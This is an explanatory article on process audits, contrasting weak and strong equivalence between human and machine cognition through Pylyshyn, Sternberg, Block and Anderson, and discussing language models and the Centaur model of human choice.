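# Process audits: testing whether an AI system reaches its answers the way people do

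## What it means to reach an answer in the same way

A process audit scores how a person or an AI system reaches an answer, as well as the answer itself. The idea comes from cognitive psychology, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s wanted to know whether computer programs solved problems the way people do. The question is current again because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often produce writing that is hard to distinguish from a competent person's work.

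Arithmetic is the simplest case of reaching the same answer in different ways. To multiply 12 by 13, a pupil who learned long multiplication works out 12 × 3 = 36 and 12 × 10 = 120, then adds the two. A computer stores 12 as the binary string 1100. Since 13 is 8 + 4 + 1, it can shift that string three places to the left (96), shift it two places (48), leave it where it is (12), and add the results. Both get 156. In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used machine arithmetic as his example of intelligent behaviour that a machine produces quite differently from a human mind. The answer doesn't show which method a solver used, but other evidence might, such as which sums take longer, what kinds of mistakes the solver makes, and what happens when the numbers get very large.

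### Weak and strong equivalence

Two systems are weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent, in the sense Pylyshyn developed in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), when they also use the same algorithm (step-by-step procedure) on the same functional architecture. A system's functional architecture is the basic operations, memory and limits that it has to build its algorithms from. The pupil and the computer are weakly equivalent at multiplication when the pupil makes no mistakes, but they are not strongly equivalent. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, tests only for weak equivalence, as *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) points out.

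Some theorists once held that weak equivalence was enough for an explanation of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) traces this claim to a radical form of functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. The paper adds that the position has been widely criticized in recent decades. The multiplication case shows why. A theory that children multiply by shifting binary strings would predict every correct answer a child gives, but it would be false.

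The usual way to sort this out is with three levels of description that the vision scientist David Marr proposed. His computational level concerns what function a system computes (here, the product of two numbers). The algorithmic level concerns the steps by which it does so, and the implementational level the physical stuff that carries out the steps. Weak equivalence is agreement at the computational level and strong equivalence is agreement at the algorithmic level. Neither requires the same hardware. A program that multiplied digit by digit, carrying as the pupil carries, would share a procedure with the pupil while sharing no physical parts. (Other people's levels do not always line up with Marr's. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, lists parallel schemes by Newell, Anderson and Pylyshyn himself, whose top level is about what a system knows and wants.)

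Equivalence can also come in degrees. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes a range from purely functional models, which reproduce what a human faculty does by any means, to purely structural models, which reproduce its mechanisms but cannot be built in practice. On that view, most current AI systems, including language models, belong with the functional models.

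### Functional architecture

A system's functional architecture is distinct from its hardware, as Pylyshyn illustrates with a desk calculator. If the printing is faint, the explanation is electrical or mechanical. If the calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but addition takes the same time for both, the explanation is its algorithm. If the last digit is sometimes off by one compared with the same sum done by hand, the explanation is that the calculator's registers, the slots in which it stores numbers, have room for only so many digits. Register size is part of the architecture, and two calculators with completely different circuits can share it. *Implementing Architectures*, a textbook chapter, accordingly puts functional architecture at the algorithmic level, as the source of the primitive operations from which algorithms are made. Pylyshyn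 compares functional architecture to the manual of a programming language, a comparison that Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* (2022) repeats. The manual lists the instructions available to a programmer, and so shows which programs are possible.

The standard covers architecture as well as the algorithm because, as Pylyshyn argues in *Computation and Cognition*, every algorithm presumes some architecture. Some computers can fetch a stored item by name in one step. The machine that Alan Turing described in the 1930s keeps its symbols in a row on a tape, so it can only imitate that step with a long series of smaller moves. In Pylyshyn's view, the imitated computer runs the fetch-by-name algorithm, and Turing's machine does not run it directly. The claim that two systems use the same algorithm therefore has no definite content until somebody says what counts as a single step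 in each. Pylyshyn concludes that a model cannot count as strongly equivalent to human thought without independent evidence about the human architecture.

This condition is very demanding. Nobody has a full description of how the human mind works, and in 1998 Pylyshyn still called finding one the most fundamental problem in cognitive science. Even choosing the size of a step is hard. In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who pioneered computer models of human problem-solving, pointed out that if the steps in a model are too big, the real problem-solving may happen inside one of them, and if they are too small, each choice looks arbitrary because the reason for it lies in some larger plan. Pylyshyn proposes that a step is primitive only if the system passes through no intermediate representations on the way. Evidence of an intermediate state therefore shows that a step is not primitive,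 but finding no such evidence may just mean that the experimenter did not think of a way to detect one.

A regular pattern in a system's behaviour may also come from what the system knows, and be no evidence of how it is built. Pylyshyn asks his readers to imagine a sealed box that emits electrical spikes. A double spike nearly always comes before a single one, except after one particular longer pattern, when the order flips. A program could easily reproduce this perfectly, but the box is transmitting English in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted German instead, the regularity would disappear even though the wiring hadn't changed.

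Pylyshyn thinks something similar happened in research on mental imagery. Stephen Kosslyn had asked people to memorise a map and then imagine looking from place to place on it, and found that they took longer when the places were further apart. Many researchers took this as a discovery about the mind's architecture, namely that mental images have something like spatial size. But when Pylyshyn and his colleagues had people imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another, the time no longer depended on the distance. Perhaps people in the original experiment were acting out what they knew about looking across a real map. This complicates an audit, because a machine could match people on a pattern like Kosslyn's by having picked up the same knowledge, even if its underlying machinery is quite different.

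### A second meaning of "strong equivalence"

Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's standard is the wrong one for AI. A transformer (the kind of neural network behind current language models) is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain, and they see no reason why it should, since part of the value of different kinds of intelligence is that they work differently. But they also think weak equivalence requires too little, so they propose a standard between the two. Under this standard, systems match to the extent that they share seven features of how a solver works, such as trying and revising, or changing course when the material proves difficult to work with, though each system may realise these features in its own way.

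Unfortunately they call this new grade "strong equivalence", and rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence". The same two words now stand for a match in algorithm and architecture in one literature and for a match in working habits in another. From here on, strong equivalence means what Pylyshyn meant by it, and the looser standard goes by the name of seven-feature correspondence. In Marr's terms the looser standard falls somewhere between the computational and the algorithmic level: finer than a comparison of outputs, coarser than a comparison of steps. (A third phrase is also in circulation. Rmus and colleagues write of "process equivalence", by which they mean that statistical tests on chosen measures of behaviour cannot tell machines from people.)

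A chess player and a chess program could both try moves, abandon them and revise their plans, and so share several of the seven features, yet choose their moves by procedures that have almost nothing in common. Whether that counts as "the same process" depends on what one wants to know. Richardson and colleagues want to know whether a system does the kind of work they think intelligence consists of, and their standard may well be the better one for that purpose. It cannot support a claim that the system computes as people do, and they do not say that it can.

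### The course of the work and the computation behind it

"Process" is ambiguous in a related way. It can mean the observable course of the work, such as the drafts, the crossings-out, the order in which someone opens documents or clicks on options, and the remarks they make while thinking aloud, or it can mean the internal computation that produces all this. Two processes can match in the first sense but differ in the second. For example, a programmer could write software that multiplies by shifting binary strings and then prints out a long multiplication, carries included. Anyone who scored only the printout would judge that the software matched a pupil who used long multiplication.

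Existing audits mostly measure the observable course. When Richardson and colleagues introduced the phrase "process audit" they meant a test that scores a solver's conduct over the whole of a task, using a person's think-aloud transcript or a machine's record of its steps. They count it as an advantage that such a test does not depend on the solver's algorithm, because one can then give it to people and machines alike. That is a real advantage. The price is that a good score leaves the internal computation open. (The phrase has a wider use in what follows, for any test of how a solver reaches an answer, including tests that look inside.)

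We can at least describe a language model's internal computation. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long piece of arithmetic whose fixed constants, the weights, are set by training. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the network turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, so that the list for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" comes to reflect that "it" is the class. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. At the end, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", for example, the token "be" should get a high probability. One run from input to output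 is a forward pass. The software around the network then adds a likely token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

The objective used to train a network doesn't fully describe what the network does. A model might learn to predict the text of arithmetic problems by memorising them, or by a procedure that really does add, and we can only find out which by studying the trained model. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common claim that a model just predicts the next word. That claim also leaves out part of the training. Predicting the next token is the objective of the first and largest phase, but later phases train the model for other things, such as giving responses that people rate highly.

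Many models also write out intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. This text can fall on both sides of the distinction. It belongs to the observable course of the work because a reader can see it, but it can also be part of the computation because the network takes it in as input on every later forward pass. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. Richardson and colleagues interpret the research to mean that the written steps contribute to the answer when a task is too hard for the model to solve without them, but may play no part in it on other tasks.

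An agent combines a model with software, often called a scaffold, that lets the model plan, use tools such as a search engine, and revise its work over many steps. The log of these steps is the closest thing a machine has to a person's crossed-out drafts. The scaffold also makes it less clear what the architecture is, because a model with a calculator has different basic operations from the model alone. An auditor therefore has to decide which of the two to audit.

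### Why anyone would want to know

The oldest reason to test how a model reaches its answers is scientific. A model must do more than match people's answers to serve as a theory of how they think. In *Can Large Language Models Inform Cognitive Science?*, Dawson uses ELIZA as a warning. This 1960s program held conversations with people, although its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, had built no language understanding into it. Dawson trains small neural networks and then looks inside to see what they have learned, and he finds both familiar and unfamiliar methods. In a network that solved logic problems, he and his colleagues found rules like those taught in a philosophy course. His musical networks treated notes six semitones apart, such as C and F sharp, as the same note, so they used six pitch classes instead of the twelve in standard music theory. Either result would have been hard to guess from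 the networks' answers.

A more recent reason is that some researchers use language models in place of human participants in experiments. Richardson and colleagues cite analyses which argue that matching behaviour does not show a shared mechanism. This matters because a model is most useful as a substitute where no human data exist yet, so nobody has checked that its outputs match people's. The only ground for trusting it there is some reason to think that whatever made it agree with people before will also apply in the new case.

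Millière and Buckner warn that a model can answer correctly without having the competence being tested, for instance because the test questions were in its training data or because a superficial cue happens to accompany the correct answer. A model choosing between "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinet" will choose "is" whether it finds the subject of the sentence or just matches the verb to the nearest noun. After "The keys to the cabinet", the first method gives "are" and the second gives "is". Modern language models do well on a wide range of tests like this one, which is decent evidence that they are sensitive to grammatical structure. A model can also have an ability and still answer poorly, when something unrelated to the ability interferes. A model can be competent without working like a person, so an audit of competence only has to rule out superficial shortcuts.

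Knowing the process also helps predict failures. Someone who knows the size of a calculator's registers can predict which sums it will get slightly wrong. Such predictions would be very useful for language models, because a superficial change in the wording of a task can often make their performance collapse, and a list of past correct answers doesn't reveal this weakness.

Often, though, a matching output is enough. A person doing their taxes doesn't need to know whether the calculator carries digits the way a schoolchild does. Matching outputs are also enough when people can check each answer directly, as when a bilingual editor reads through a translation, or when the cases tested so far resemble the ones to come. Mathematicians can occasionally prove that a program will always give the outputs a certain function requires, even though testing can cover only finitely many inputs. A user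 who has such a proof for a multiplication program has no practical reason to ask whether it multiplies the way a person does.

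## Why matching answers do not show a matching process

A pupil who says that 7 × 8 is 56 may have worked it out or may just remember it from the times table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that only looks up replies, from a store where its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge in a Turing test types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that remark and prints the next line. After each further remark, it finds a stored conversation that starts with everything said so far and again prints the next line. The conversation looks intelligent, but any intelligence in it came from the programmers.

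*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) describes, for any output, a set of mechanisms that could have produced it. One mechanism might break a problem into parts and solve each part, another might reproduce the answer to a similar problem from its training data, and another might pick up on the format of a multiple-choice question. Someone who sees only the output can't tell which mechanism produced it. This problem is called underdetermination, which means that several processes fit the same data equally well. A longer test doesn't remove the problem, at least in principle, because Block's programmers could always write a longer table.

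In practice nobody could build the machine. Suppose that only ten words could sensibly come next at any point in a conversation. There would then be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, argue that a scientist who gets prompt and sensible answers to virtually any question may therefore infer that the machine really is intelligent. (They describe the table as infinite. For a conversation of limited length it would be finite, but that hardly helps the people who have to build it.)

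So Block's argument refutes the claim that the right answers logically guarantee intelligence, but it is not evidence that any actual chatbot works by lookup. Lookup is practical in small domains. Chess programs consult tables that give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and an auditor who uses a small, fixed set of test questions has to consider that the system may be looking up its answers too. A complete table is not feasible for open conversation, but many other processes could still produce matching answers. The pupil and the computer in the earlier example both multiply without a complete table, and they still use different procedures.

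### Pylyshyn's ways past weak equivalence

In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn describes several kinds of evidence that can distinguish between models that give the same answers. Each kind depends on assumptions that could be false.

The most direct evidence of how people reach an answer comes from observing them as they work. Psychologists have asked people to think aloud while solving problems, filmed their hands and recorded where they look. If a person mentions a subgoal that only one of two models sets up, that favours that model. This method assumes that people's reports describe real stages of their work, but people may tidy up their account afterwards, and they often leave stages out.

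Mistakes can reveal a procedure when correct answers don't. In the late 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built a model called BUGGY, which traces children's errors in subtraction to particular faulty rules. Suppose a child writes 52 − 17 = 45. The child may have taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever was on top. That rule also predicts 81 − 36 = 55, and a correct answer to 58 − 17, where the smaller digits are already at the bottom. If the child's answers fit, the rule is a better explanation than carelessness. As Pylyshyn points out, researchers built these detailed models without any transcripts or timings. They assumed that children really use the set of rules that explains the most errors with the least machinery. Scientists normally reason this way, but it takes more steps of inference than working from a transcript, and a different set of rules might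 explain the same errors.

Cognitive penetrability is Pylyshyn's test for whether a pattern comes from the functional architecture or from what a person believes and wants. As in the experiment with imagined lights, if a new belief or goal changes the pattern in a way that makes sense, the pattern can't simply be a fixed property of the architecture. A faster heartbeat in someone who expects an attack doesn't count, because the heart rate isn't inferred from the belief.

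This test assumes that the architecture stays fixed while beliefs and goals change. It is also hard to apply, because experimenters only observe the whole person. If behavior changes with a new belief, the belief may have affected a different part of the process from the one they are studying. A pattern that doesn't change may still depend on a belief, because people don't draw every conclusion that follows from what they know, and some beliefs are very hard to change. Pylyshyn's own emphasis shifted. In 1984 he held that beliefs can influence most of perception, apart from an initial component that converts light into signals. Pylyshyn (1999), *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, argued that beliefs cannot influence visual perception. In a familiar illusion, for example, two lines of equal length can still look unequal after one has measured them.

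Pylyshyn's remaining criterion, complexity equivalence, concerns how the amount of work grows as the input changes. This growth is more informative than the total amount of work, which can differ between a fast computer and a slow one running the same algorithm. A computer that can fetch a stored symbol by name needs about the same number of steps whether it has stored ten symbols or ten thousand. When a Turing machine imitates this, the number of steps rises with the square of the number of symbols, so a thousand times as many symbols require a million times as many steps.

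Many methods of sorting a list of *n* items take a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*, so varying the list's length does not tell them apart. A tester has to vary something else, such as how widely the values are spread. Pylyshyn's criterion is strict enough to separate two programs that search a list in different orders, though many theorists would say they use the same algorithm. Even so, he considers complexity equivalence necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

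Psychologists cannot count the steps in a person's thinking, so they usually measure response time, on the assumption that more steps take longer. Pylyshyn cautions that response time can also depend on things other than the algorithm. A computer may be slow on one occasion because a mechanical arm had further to travel across a disk. A person could also, in principle, imitate some other architecture step by step and give each step its own constant duration, in which case the experimenter would be timing the imitation. Pylyshyn replies that in the range where many of the regularities appear, around 20 to 100 milliseconds per operation, psychologists assume that they are timing basic operations, and that this assumption is justified if it continues to yield results that other methods confirm.

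### Sternberg's memory-scanning task

The standard example of this kind of inference is an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. He showed people a list of one to six digits, then a single test digit, and asked them to indicate as fast as possible whether the test digit had been on the list. They rarely made mistakes, so the answers themselves revealed next to nothing about how they did it. But the average response time rose in a nearly straight line, by about 38 milliseconds for each digit on the list:

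response time ≈ 400 + 38*n* milliseconds,

where *n* is the number of digits. People took about 440 milliseconds with a list of one and about 630 with a list of six.

The obvious explanation is that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, and that each comparison takes 38 milliseconds. The other 400 milliseconds go on steps that don't depend on the list, such as recognising the test digit and moving a hand. Sternberg found that response time rose with list length at roughly the same rate for "yes" and "no" answers. He concluded that people run through the whole list even after they have found the digit, which few would have guessed from introspection. If people stopped at a match, a "yes" with a list of four would take two and a half comparisons on average and a "no" would take all four, so response time would rise half as fast with list length for "yes" as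 for "no".

In the early 1970s the mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed that a process which compares all the digits at once can produce the same line. Suppose one comparison takes 38 milliseconds with the mind's full capacity, and simultaneous comparisons share that capacity equally. With four digits, each comparison runs at a quarter of full speed, so all four finish after 4 × 38 = 152 milliseconds. Four comparisons in a row also take 152 milliseconds, and the two processes take equal time for every other length of list too.

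A one-at-a-time search and a search that shares its capacity among comparisons can still produce the same response times when comparison times vary at random. Suppose that a comparison at full capacity has the same chance of finishing at every instant, with an average wait of 38 milliseconds. If four comparisons share the capacity, each is a quarter as likely to finish at any given instant, but there are four of them, so the average wait for the first to finish is still 38 milliseconds. Its capacity then passes to the other three, so the average wait for each later finish is also 38 milliseconds. The total averages 152 milliseconds, as it does in a one-at-a-time search. The whole distribution of response times is also the same, so collecting more response times wouldn't help tell the two searches apart.

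The straight line does rule out some possibilities. If all the comparisons ran at once, each taking 38 milliseconds on average with the same random variation and no shared resources, people would only have to wait for the slowest one. The second digit would then add 19 milliseconds on average and the sixth only about 6, so the line would flatten into a curve. Sternberg's result is therefore decent evidence that something limits how much comparing people can do at once, but much weaker evidence about the order in which they do it.

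To choose between the two surviving explanations, an experimenter needs a different kind of evidence, such as the intermediate states of the search. Halfway through a list of four, a one-at-a-time search has finished two comparisons and not started the other two, whereas in the simplest version of the shared process all four are half done. In 1969 Sternberg also introduced a method that Konigsberg describes as a way of working out the stages of a task from response times. If the effects of two changes to the task simply add up, the changes probably act on different stages. For example, if blurring the test digit added 50 milliseconds however long the list was, the blur would seem to slow the recognition of the digit and not the comparisons. If the blur added more time for longer lists, it would more likely be slowing the comparisons. The method assumes that the stages run one after another,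 and after Townsend's result one can't take that for granted.

### Anderson's argument and the replies

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour cannot determine both a mental representation and the processes that work on it, because a change to one can make up for a change to the other. He was writing about the dispute over whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like lists of statements, but his argument covers any theory with these two parts.

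The construction is simple. Let *P* be the process by which the picture theory turns one mental picture into the next, for example by rotating it. Let *f* be a function that converts each picture into a list of statements, without losing anything, so that *f*⁻¹ can convert the list back. The list theory can then use the process

*P*′ = *f* ∘ *P* ∘ *f*⁻¹,

which one reads from right to left: turn the list back into a picture, do what the picture theory does, and turn the result into a list. If the list theory makes the matching conversions when it takes in a scene and when it gives an answer, then both theories give the same answer to every question.

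Response times don't obviously settle the matter. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures at different orientations and asked whether the two were the same object. The time people took rose in a straight line with the angle between the drawings, by roughly a second for every 60 degrees. A list theory could predict exactly the same line if all the coordinates on the list changed by one degree at a time, with each change taking a sixtieth of a second. Konigsberg's claim that the internal process had to have a structure that mirrored physical rotation is therefore too strong.

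Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusions. One of the fallacies Hayes-Roth listed is the assumption that an invertible function links the states of the two theories. The whole construction depends on that function, *f*. If the list contains only statements such as "the cup is to the left of the plate", it omits the distances, and nobody can rebuild the picture from it. A theory with that list will make different predictions from the picture theory about any task that depends on distance.

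Hayes-Roth also rejected the idea that a list theory is as credible as a picture theory just because it can accommodate results that seemed to favour pictures. For example, a list theory can explain the slope in Shepard and Metzler's rotation experiment by assuming that coordinates change one degree at a time, but nothing about lists requires this. If the experiment had found a flat line, a list theory could have fitted it just as easily by changing every coordinate in a single step. The picture theory at least gave some reason to expect a slope.

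Pylyshyn made a similar complaint in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, although he was a leading critic of the picture theory. An unlimited number of models fit any finite set of observations, in physics as much as in psychology. With enough ingenuity, one could write laws of nature that fit every observation so far and still make the Earth flat. Nobody concludes that the Earth's shape is unknowable, because scientists also want a theory to cover new observations without being revised. A theory with as many adjustable parts as data points hasn't explained the data.

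This is a good answer to someone who demands certainty before choosing a theory. It works less well against Townsend, because the one-at-a-time search and the shared-capacity process are both simple, and both fit Sternberg's line without modification.

Pylyshyn's more specific answer was that a theory should treat some kinds of behaviour differently from others. A linguist collects the sentences people utter, but also asks people which sentences sound right and uses those judgements as evidence about sentence structure. Similarly, a psychologist collects a person's solution to a problem and uses response times or spoken comments as evidence about how the person reached it. A good model has to produce the solution by a process that would take that long. A program that merely calculates the expected response time and prints it beside the answer doesn't explain the time. This requirement rules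 out most models that give the right answer, because their processes would take the wrong amount of time, but it sometimes leaves more than one.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* disputes even part of this. According to that paper, evidence about processing time and the like cannot decide between competing computational models unless the kinds of state in the models really do correspond to kinds of brain state, and research into mental procedures therefore has to go hand in hand with research on the brain. Anderson's claim, too, was only about what one can learn from behaviour. (With an AI system researchers can at least record everything inside, though more than one interpretation may fit those records as well.)

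We can still test theories against each other if they are specific enough to make different predictions. For example, one could claim that the machine, like people in Sternberg's experiment, does a fixed amount of extra work for each item on the list. This predicts that a graph of work against list length will be a straight line, so the claim is false if the machine's work doesn't depend on the length of the list. The broader claim that the machine searches memory the way people do makes no particular prediction. Even if the machine does produce a straight line, which would support the specific claim, it might be sharing capacity across items where people go one at a time, or the other way round. Process measures are therefore better at ruling out strong equivalence than at establishing it, and even ruling it out depends on the assumption that the measure tracks the steps.

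### Inferring process from behaviour in AI systems

The same disagreement has returned in arguments about language models. Konigsberg compares the way researchers evaluate AI to behaviourism, which dominated academic psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century and accepted only observable behaviour as evidence. He argues that no test of inputs and outputs alone can show whether a system reasons or remembers, and that better benchmarks of the same type won't help.

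His own examples support a more modest conclusion. In one of them, Shi and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models of the time dropped, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Konigsberg takes this as a sign of memorisation and says that the researchers found it by going beyond the behavioural framework. But Shi and colleagues still gave the models questions and looked at the answers. What they changed was the choice of questions. (Memorisation is also not the only explanation. Irrelevant numbers can mislead people as well, so one would want human scores on the same altered problems.)

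Konigsberg then proposes a test that is behavioural in the same way. The auditor gives a system some problems with a familiar structure and new content, and others with a new structure and familiar content. Konigsberg expects a system that reasons by combining principles to do well on the first group and struggle with the second, and a system that memorises to show the opposite pattern. If that is right, the auditor can't tell the two systems apart from a single score and has to compare their scores across the two groups.

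Palminteri and Wu defend inference from behaviour more generally. Their subject is machine consciousness, but much of the argument applies to any mental process. They point out that psychologists worked out the computations behind human thought by asking what would best explain people's behaviour, since nobody can read the brain's computations directly. Language models are similarly opaque. It would therefore be odd to insist on verifying a computation inside the machine before attributing a process to it, when nobody has met that standard for people. They set out the inference with Bayes' rule:

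P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) / P(B).

Here C is the hypothesis that the system has some process, B is the behaviour, P(C) is how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand, and P(C | B) is how likely it should seem afterwards.

Behaviour can be weak or strong evidence that a machine uses a humanlike process, depending on which behaviour an auditor looks at. As an invented example, suppose the auditor thinks the machine is equally likely to use the process or not. The machine gives a correct answer, which has a 95% chance with the process and a 90% chance without it. The auditor's confidence that the machine uses the process should rise from 50% to about 51%. Now suppose the machine instead makes an odd mistake that people also make, which has a 95% chance with the process and a 10% chance without it. The auditor's confidence should rise from 50% to about 90%.

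Behaviour of the second type is hard to find. Palminteri and Wu acknowledge that this is a particular problem with language models, because developers train them to display the traits that people normally take as signs of conscious thought. A trait that almost any well-trained model would display is almost useless as evidence. Even if an auditor accepted their whole conclusion, it would not establish strong equivalence. They argue that one can attribute consciousness to a system without first showing that it runs the same computations as people, so the attribution can't be a reason to think that the computations are the same.

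Because answers underdetermine the process that produced them, they also can't show that a model's process is unlike human thought, and neither can a one-line description of its training. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) criticise people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors or "just" machines without saying which capacity they lack. The first label is another case of the redescription fallacy. They reply that, since evolution selects for reproduction, one could equally call human beings "just next-child producers". They also argue that anyone who says a model only memorises should show how far it relies on memory and why that is incompatible with cognition, given that people often rely on memory in tasks that are supposed to test reasoning. They don't claim that models have cognition.

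### How far generalisation narrows the options

Limited storage, which makes Block's machine impossible, also supports a better argument from behaviour to mechanism. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to multiply, far more than the number of weights in any language model. If a model with no calculator gets such problems right whenever an auditor picks them at random, it can't have stored the answers and must contain some compact procedure. This argument gets stronger as the range of problems widens, but it doesn't show whether the procedure is long multiplication or binary shifts.

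How a system extends what it has learned to new cases can reveal more. Given 1, 2, 4, one learner may continue with 8, because each number doubles, and another with 7, because the gaps grow by one, even though their answers matched on everything they had seen. Chemla and Nefdt (2024) explain in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that training data always leave open which generalisation is right, so every learner needs some built-in preferences to go beyond them. A system's answers to new cases can reveal those preferences.

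Neural networks trained on the same examples can learn different rules. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) cites an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni, who trained several types of network on a small set of examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule was hierarchical, with parts nested inside larger parts, and the other was linear. Transformers, and an older type of network with attention added, apparently settled on the hierarchical rule. The same older type without attention settled on the linear rule, as did convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition. In this experiment, the networks' different answers to new cases did correspond to differences in how they were built.

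An auditor learns most from cases where the candidate processes predict different answers, and such cases often lie outside the familiar range. If a model and a person still agree there, that is much better evidence of a shared process than agreement on standard questions. But Chemla and Nefdt observe that developers keep the models that do well on benchmarks and drop the rest, so even a test that no model has trained on gradually becomes part of what models are selected for. A model may then agree with people on that test because engineers kept adjusting designs until one gave the same answers.

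The other reason is that a system can do many things without having the general ability we might infer in a person who did them. Chemla and Nefdt describe a large network that contains two smaller ones, each good at a different task, and a switch that sends each input to the right one. The large network can do both tasks, but the two parts need not have anything in common. Modern networks are big enough to contain many such parts, and it is hard to tell from behaviour whether they do.

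## The dispute over Centaur, a model that predicts human choices

Centaur is a language model that predicts which options people will choose in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and many colleagues made it by training an existing model on records from 160 experiments, and it predicts people's choices better than almost all of the specialised models they tested it against. Richardson and colleagues judge Centaur to be at most weakly equivalent to human cognition, but they also call it the best-built example of a system that learns from the traces of human behaviour. Centaur is therefore a good test of how much a model's agreement with people's choices can reveal about its process.

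### How Centaur learned to predict people

Binz, Akata and colleagues described Centaur in a 2024 preprint, and *Nature* published a later version in July 2025. They built the model from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in tasks on gambling, memory, learning and decision-making. They transcribed each experiment into text, so that one document holds the instructions and everything that one participant did. A typical line records that the participant pressed L and got 84 points.

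They then continued Llama's training on these documents, which is known as fine-tuning. Only the tokens for the participants' choices counted in this training, so Centaur had no incentive to get better at completing the instructions. The team left Llama's own weights alone and added small adapters. Where Llama multiplies its input *X* by a matrix of weights *W*, Centaur computes

*Y* = *XW* + *αXL*₁*L*₂,

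where *L*₁ has only eight columns, *L*₂ has only eight rows, and *α* sets how much the addition counts. If *W* is 8,000 by 8,000, it holds 64 million numbers, while *L*₁ and *L*₂ hold 128,000 between them. Over the whole model, the new weights amount to 0.15% of the old ones. Centaur therefore has essentially the same functional architecture as Llama, and nothing in the procedure added a component modelled on human memory or attention.

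The team scored Centaur by the probability it gave to the choice each person made. If that probability is *p*, the score is −ln *p*, and lower is better. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. The team had held back a tenth of the participants from training. On these people, Centaur averaged 0.44, the specialised psychological models 0.56, and Llama without fine-tuning 0.58. Those averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one experiment.

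The psychological models were at a disadvantage, though, because the team fitted one set of parameters, such as the speed of learning, to all the participants in the training data and used it for everyone in the test. Centaur reads everything a participant has done so far, so it may detect that the person learns slowly or tends to repeat a key. Some of its lead could come from adjusting to individuals in this way.

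### New stories and new tasks

The team also tested Centaur on experiments it had not seen, which is harder than predicting the choices of new people in a familiar experiment. One of these was a new version of the two-step task, which later became the main subject of dispute between the team and Centaur's critics.

In the usual version of this task, a player chooses between two rockets. One flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. On each planet the player chooses between two aliens, each with some chance of handing over treasure, and those chances change slowly over the session. Suppose a player takes the rocket that usually goes to the red planet, lands on the blue planet instead, and gets treasure there. A player who repeats rewarded choices will take the same rocket again, while a player who plans will switch to the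 other rocket because it is more likely to go to the blue planet. Psychologists call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based, and people's choices usually look like a mixture of the two.

Psych-101 contains the two-step task with rockets but not a version with magic carpets, which other researchers had run. On the carpet version, Centaur scored 0.51, the psychological model 0.61 and Llama 0.63. The team also tested Maggie's farm, a gambling game with three options. Psych-101 has games of this type with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur scored 0.42 and Llama 0.62. The psychological model, with parameters fitted to a two-option game, scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 from guessing. The team also tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of Psych-101. Centaur's 1.65 was better than Llama's 1.92, but it corresponds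 to a typical probability of only 19% for the answer the participant gave.

These tests rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, because a system that had only learned what people do with rockets couldn't predict what they do with carpets. But Centaur could still have learned statistical patterns from the transcripts, such as how often people repeat a choice after a reward, and applied them to a new story without planning anything.

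The team also ran Centaur on its own, feeding its choices back into the record. This is harder than predicting one choice at a time, because a small early error can distort every later choice. In the two-step task, some of Centaur's simulated runs looked model-free, some model-based and some mixed, as people's do. In another study, participants had predicted the moves of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur predicted the human moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%, a gap similar to that of the original participants.

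The spread of strategies in the two-step task is probably the preprint's best behavioural evidence about process. But Psych-101 contains transcripts of both kinds of player, so a system that had learned to continue transcripts could reproduce the spread whether or not it planned. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), which Richardson and colleagues cite, also reports that process measures based on behaviour could still distinguish Centaur from people.

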